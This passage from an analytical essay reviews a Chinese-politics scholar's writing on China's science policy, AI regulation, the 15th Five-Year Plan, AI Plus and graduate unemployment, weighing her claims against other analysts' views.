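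These results don't fit Yu's explanation very well. If a lack of intellectual freedom were the main obstacle, China ought to have the most trouble with open-ended research such as designing AI models, and less with manufacturing, where money and organisation matter more. So far the opposite has happened. Much of the chip gap comes from foreign export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips, which have little to do with how freely Chinese scientists can argue.

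Yu's most confident prediction was that funds for science "will most certainly fall short", because the recovery from the pandemic would need public money elsewhere. By 2026, according to China Leadership Monitor, Beijing had built a formal system across several agencies to make public and private financial institutions invest more patiently in risky technology. One would not expect this from a government short of funds for its main priority, though it doesn't prove that the money is sufficient.

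Yu's theory has a good defence. She predicted that China would struggle to become self-reliant, not that it would stop producing good research. A country that still has to import advanced chips and the machines to make them is not self-reliant, however good its AI models are. She also wrote that the policies of other countries, especially the United States and its allies, would help decide the outcome, and export controls have done so. If the IGCC and MERICS study is right that Party control has changed less in practice than on paper, Chinese researchers may still have much of the freedom she thought they were losing, and their success in AI would be consistent with her theory.

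The harm she described would also be slow to appear, which makes her forecast hard to disprove for now. A graduate who chose the civil service over a laboratory in 2023 would probably not have been leading a research team by 2026 anyway. A better test would be to compare state laboratories under close Party supervision with private companies such as DeepSeek, because the two have similar access to talent but may differ in how much freedom they give researchers.

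## Writing on AI and the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 2023 paper on the Politburo's scientists includes a short section on how China governs its digital economy, with one sentence on generative AI. Yu concentrates on two changes Beijing made in March 2023. It set up a National Data Bureau inside the NDRC, the main planning agency, to regulate the digital economy and carry out a national strategy for data and cloud computing. The Party also took direct control of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which had become increasingly important in enforcing data rules.

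She explains that the bureau would help the state direct data towards its development projects, much as it already does with land, capital and labour. Directing data has since become more important for AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' responses to the final text of the Five-Year Plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa notes that a national data market could also supply material for training AI systems.

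According to Yu, the central government issues laws and general guidance on digital matters, and provinces and cities adapt them to local conditions, often starting with pilot schemes, which Beijing later extends nationwide. Two of her five scientists had run such experiments. Ma Xingrui promoted digital currency in Shenzhen. In Zhejiang, Yuan Jiajun built up a public cloud system and encouraged a university and private tech companies to provide datasets for exporters. Yu's work on the Belt and Road describes provinces bending central policy to suit themselves, but in digital policy Beijing wants them to experiment.

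Yu concluded that China "has yet to find a workable balance" between the economic benefits of digital technology and political control over it. Her example was the requirement that generative AI embody "socialist values". She did not say how a company would meet this requirement or what it would cost, so the example shows that political control extends to AI, but not that it holds the industry back.

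The interim rules that took effect in August 2023 kept the requirement, but they don't cover systems that companies or laboratories develop but don't offer to the public in mainland China. Haiqing Yu (2026) points out in *China's Approach to AI* that observers often call China's approach to AI regulation "vertical" and the EU's "horizontal". A vertical approach sets separate rules for particular uses of a technology, whereas the EU has one broad law.

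The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes two further methods in the DigiChina forum, both included in the new Five-Year Plan. Under "trigger-based regulation", officials let a technology spread and step in when a concrete risk appears. Zhang thinks officials have treated generative AI this way. Under "sandbox regulation", they permit trials in a limited area and write the rules as they go. China has used sandboxes for driverless taxis, which now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States.

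Chinese AI has grown quickly under these arrangements, so control and growth are more compatible than Yu's example suggests. But Zhang acknowledges that waiting for trouble can lead to sudden reversals, and that an earlier crackdown on tech companies frightened investors. If a workable balance is one that companies can rely on, Yu's judgement is still partly right.

### Security alongside growth

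*China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction* (Yu, 2025) is Yu's fullest written account of the 15th plan. It appeared in *The World Today* in December, two months after the leadership published a framework for the plan and three months before China's parliament approved the final version. Yu considered the 16,000-word framework a formidable read even for native Chinese speakers.

Yu's main claim is that every plan since Deng Xiaoping began his market reforms in 1978 had put economic growth first, while the new one gives economic security equal priority. Chinese leaders wanted an economy that could withstand "even dangerous storms", a phrase Yu connects with Donald Trump's tariffs. They aimed to make more critical technology at home and to strengthen manufacturers' supply chains. She adds that China had learned to use its near-monopoly over critical minerals as leverage in trade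 negotiations.

Yu calls this "a clear break" with earlier plans. The economist Bert Hofman disagrees. In *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), he found few major surprises and a lot of continuity with the previous two plans. Yu's earlier work partly supports him, because she had written that the Party first signalled its move away from double-digit growth in 2017. Her article also describes the plan as the "final consolidation" of a move towards technology-led growth, which is hard to reconcile with a clear break.

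The emphasis has changed, though. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, calls the plan's technology agenda sharper and more driven by security than the last one. He notes that Beijing drafted the previous plan before the main American controls on chip exports and the boom in generative AI. Yu is right that security has taken on new importance, though she dates the change too late.

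Yu still considers growth very important. China wants to raise its GDP per head, then $13,800, to the level of a mid-tier developed country, which she estimates would take growth of around 5 per cent a year. Chatham House's *China's Five Year Plan commits to economic resilience* (2026), a March comment of unconfirmed authorship, reports a target of 4.5 to 5 per cent, the lowest since published records began in the 1990s. Accepting a lower target is consistent with Yu's view that growth no longer comes first.

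The same comment says that research spending will be around 7 per cent higher over the five years than over the previous five. The correct figure is probably 7 per cent a year. Otherwise research would shrink as a share of an economy growing by more than 4 per cent annually, which would not fit a plan built around technology.

Yu discussed the plan again in April 2026 at a public event with two colleagues, recorded in Chatham House's *Same engine, new fuel*. By her figures, war in the Middle East had by then raised petrol prices by about 25 per cent worldwide but only about 10 per cent in China. She thought this had strengthened Xi's belief in self-reliance and might persuade the public too. But she said the strategy still left China dependent on open shipping routes, because high-end manufacturing needs imported raw materials and about 90 per cent of China's trade goes by sea.

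### Who directs the money

In Yu's view, two slogans in the framework sum up the industrial policy. The first, "new quality productive force", means a shift from low-cost manufacturing to industries based on innovation. Under the previous plan, Beijing sought breakthroughs in AI, robotics and quantum computing. Over the next five years, Yu writes, it expects companies to turn such advances into large-scale production and to lead in newer fields such as low-altitude flight.

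She contrasts this with older policies meant mostly to increase China's share of world export markets. David Lubin, an economist who spoke alongside her in April, thought exports and market share were still central. He noted that private consumption was 40 per cent of GDP in both 2005 and 2025, despite two decades of official talk about shifting the economy towards household spending. That suggests China's growth model has changed less than its products have.

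Chinese manufacturers often crowd into the same industry and cut prices until profits disappear, a problem known in China as "involution". Some then need repeated rescues from state banks. Yu also notes that the framework contains little about this problem beyond an instruction to provinces not to duplicate one another's industries. If every province invests in AI and robots, the problem could easily recur in those industries.

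Yu's second slogan, the "new national system", means even stronger central control over how the state allocates money and other resources to strategic sectors. Semiconductors are the clearest example. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's article for the think tank MERICS, cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for chip companies.

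In April, however, when a student asked how state funding affected Chinese AI companies, Yu replied that the state did not lead the process alone. She said the technology is so new to officials that companies propose the projects, ask for money and become "de facto" decision-makers. Officials then tend to fund companies they already know. She gave the example of a robotics company in Hangzhou whose chair had joined a body that makes policy on humanoid robots. According to Chatham House's record, she was drawing on research for a forthcoming paper.

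Her doctoral thesis makes the same argument about state-owned energy companies instead of robot makers, almost word for word. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, provides supporting evidence in the DigiChina forum. He reports that the final plan promises companies a bigger part in major decisions about technology, and gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods and partners on state-funded projects. He cautions that the plan gives few specifics.

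The two accounts are compatible if Beijing chooses the sectors while companies shape what happens inside them. Yu's December article describes only Beijing's role. One example from Hangzhou can't establish how often companies have this influence, and a company may sit on an advisory body with little say over the budget.

At the April discussion, James Kynge, another China specialist at Chatham House, said American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China had failed completely. Yu called them an "accelerator" for China's own chip industry and mentioned cheap electricity, water and good roads as further advantages. She had similarly written in her 2023 paper that efforts by the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to technology had accelerated Xi's drive for self-reliance.

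The controls can speed up China's domestic production and still hurt its AI companies. Arcesati says these companies are short of computing power, and that Beijing lets them use some foreign chips for advanced work while Huawei and others catch up. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the controls have pushed planners to get more out of the hardware China already has, by pooling computing power nationally and moving companies to large cloud providers. Planners would have less need to do this if the controls had failed completely.

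### AI Plus

AI takes up only a small part of Yu's December article. She describes AI Plus as an initiative to bring AI into every part of the economy and "social governance", the Party's term for managing society. She also mentions proposals to use AI in elderly care. She regards elderly care as only one symptom of an ageing population and finds the framework vague on how to encourage couples to have children.

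Technology specialists give AI a much larger place in the plan. Triolo calls it the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the final text, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Arcesati describes the initiative's August 2025 targets, under which AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as writing software or booking a trip, as well as answering questions.) She sees these numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to put their effort, and would rather judge the policy by output per worker than by the number of robots installed.

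Yu is strongest on the politics behind those signals. In April she told a Chatham House audience that every major Chinese policy initiative is first of all a political campaign. The Party will hold its next congress in October 2027, and provincial leaders who hope for a Politburo seat need a record that includes growth and investment in technology. That gives them a personal reason to promote AI.

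Schaefer described how local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether the electricity grid could cope or whether anyone needed the computing power. The new plan gives the central government more say over where they go. Kynge offered a more commercial explanation for the spread of AI, saying that companies adopt it because their competitors have. Both explanations are plausible, and they probably apply to different things. An ambitious official can get a data centre built, but a factory manager who sees no benefit from AI has little reason to use it much.

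### The jobs objection

Yu's main doubt about the plan is about jobs. In December she wrote that AI Plus might create work for AI engineers, data specialists and content creators, but that many people had built their skills in property and services. A builder or an estate agent who loses a job can't easily become a data specialist. She thought the framework gave little detail on where new jobs would come from.

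Yu found a partial answer in the framework's infrastructure plans. Beijing prefers building to consumer subsidies, and much of the money would go to projects such as mobile networks and urban utilities, which need workers. The government would also open more of these projects to private companies. Yu thought this could help if the companies found the projects profitable, but she was unsure it would replace the jobs lost in property, construction and services. If it didn't, rising inequality and frustration among the young could threaten the Party's authority.

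Others share the concern. MLex's *China's Five-Year Plan reveals fundamental economic tensions* (2026) lists progress in AI and the protection of employment among the plan's conflicting aims. Chatham House's March comment adds a reason that Yu's article lacks: high-tech industries need a lot of capital and relatively few workers, so they can't absorb all the graduates China produces. That makes the problem harder, because retraining helps only if there are enough jobs to retrain for.

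By April, Yu had shifted her focus from displaced workers to graduates. She said the office jobs many of them wanted had come from the property and internet booms and were disappearing, while factories in southern China couldn't find enough highly skilled workers. She blamed a mismatch between what schools teach and what employers want. By her count, four of the plan's 18 chapters dealt with algorithms, AI and the digital economy, and another covered education. She took the education chapter as a sign that policymakers might already expect AI to cause large job losses and wanted to change the syllabus in time.

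AI can't explain the whole problem. Quoting from memory, Lubin said the average starting salary for graduates of Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, fell from perhaps $35,000 in 2019 to about $20,000 in 2023, before AI had much effect. The timing suggests that the property crash and a slow economy had already weakened the job market. Yu's December argument depends only on new industries hiring different people from the old ones, not on AI replacing anyone.

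She also gave a reason why unemployment might cause less unrest than she had feared in December. Many people in their twenties are only children whose parents have generous pensions, and some parents would rather support them at home than see them take factory work or suffer from stress. This may give the government more time. Yu didn't discuss the families of construction workers, who can rely less on this kind of support because many have no such pension.

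### AI safety and international rules

Yu does not appear to have said anything in public about AI safety, the talks between the United States and China on AI, or WAICO, the world AI organisation China has proposed. She had plenty of occasions to do so in 2026. In May the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from a security centre at Tsinghua. In July Xi spoke in Shanghai about preventing loss of control over AI and creating a global framework to govern it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, discusses the speech.

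At the April event, the chair asked her colleague Kynge whether the Party feared losing control to tech companies and autonomous systems. Kynge said officials had begun to worry about the security of OpenClaw, a foreign-made AI agent that had become hugely popular in China, but that Beijing's general attitude was still to "let it rip". Asked about the American company Anthropic, which had withheld a powerful model from the public, he said he could think of no comparable case in China. Yu did not comment on either point.

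In August, Kynge (2026) wrote in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* that China wanted to set the rules for using AI as its models caught up with American ones. A month later, Krasodomski (2026) urged readers in *Is AI really getting out of control?* to take a warning from Anthropic seriously, but not to let it be used as an excuse to entrench American AI companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Neither article is evidence of what Yu thinks.

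She came closest to discussing the risks of AI in a remark about privacy in April. Asked why people in China seemed so willing to try new AI tools, she said that her mother, who is about 70, had tried to explain OpenClaw to her. She attributed people's enthusiasm to a respect for science dating back to the 1950s and to official propaganda about AI's convenience and efficiency. She said people talked much less about intrusions into their privacy and how much data the government could collect on them.
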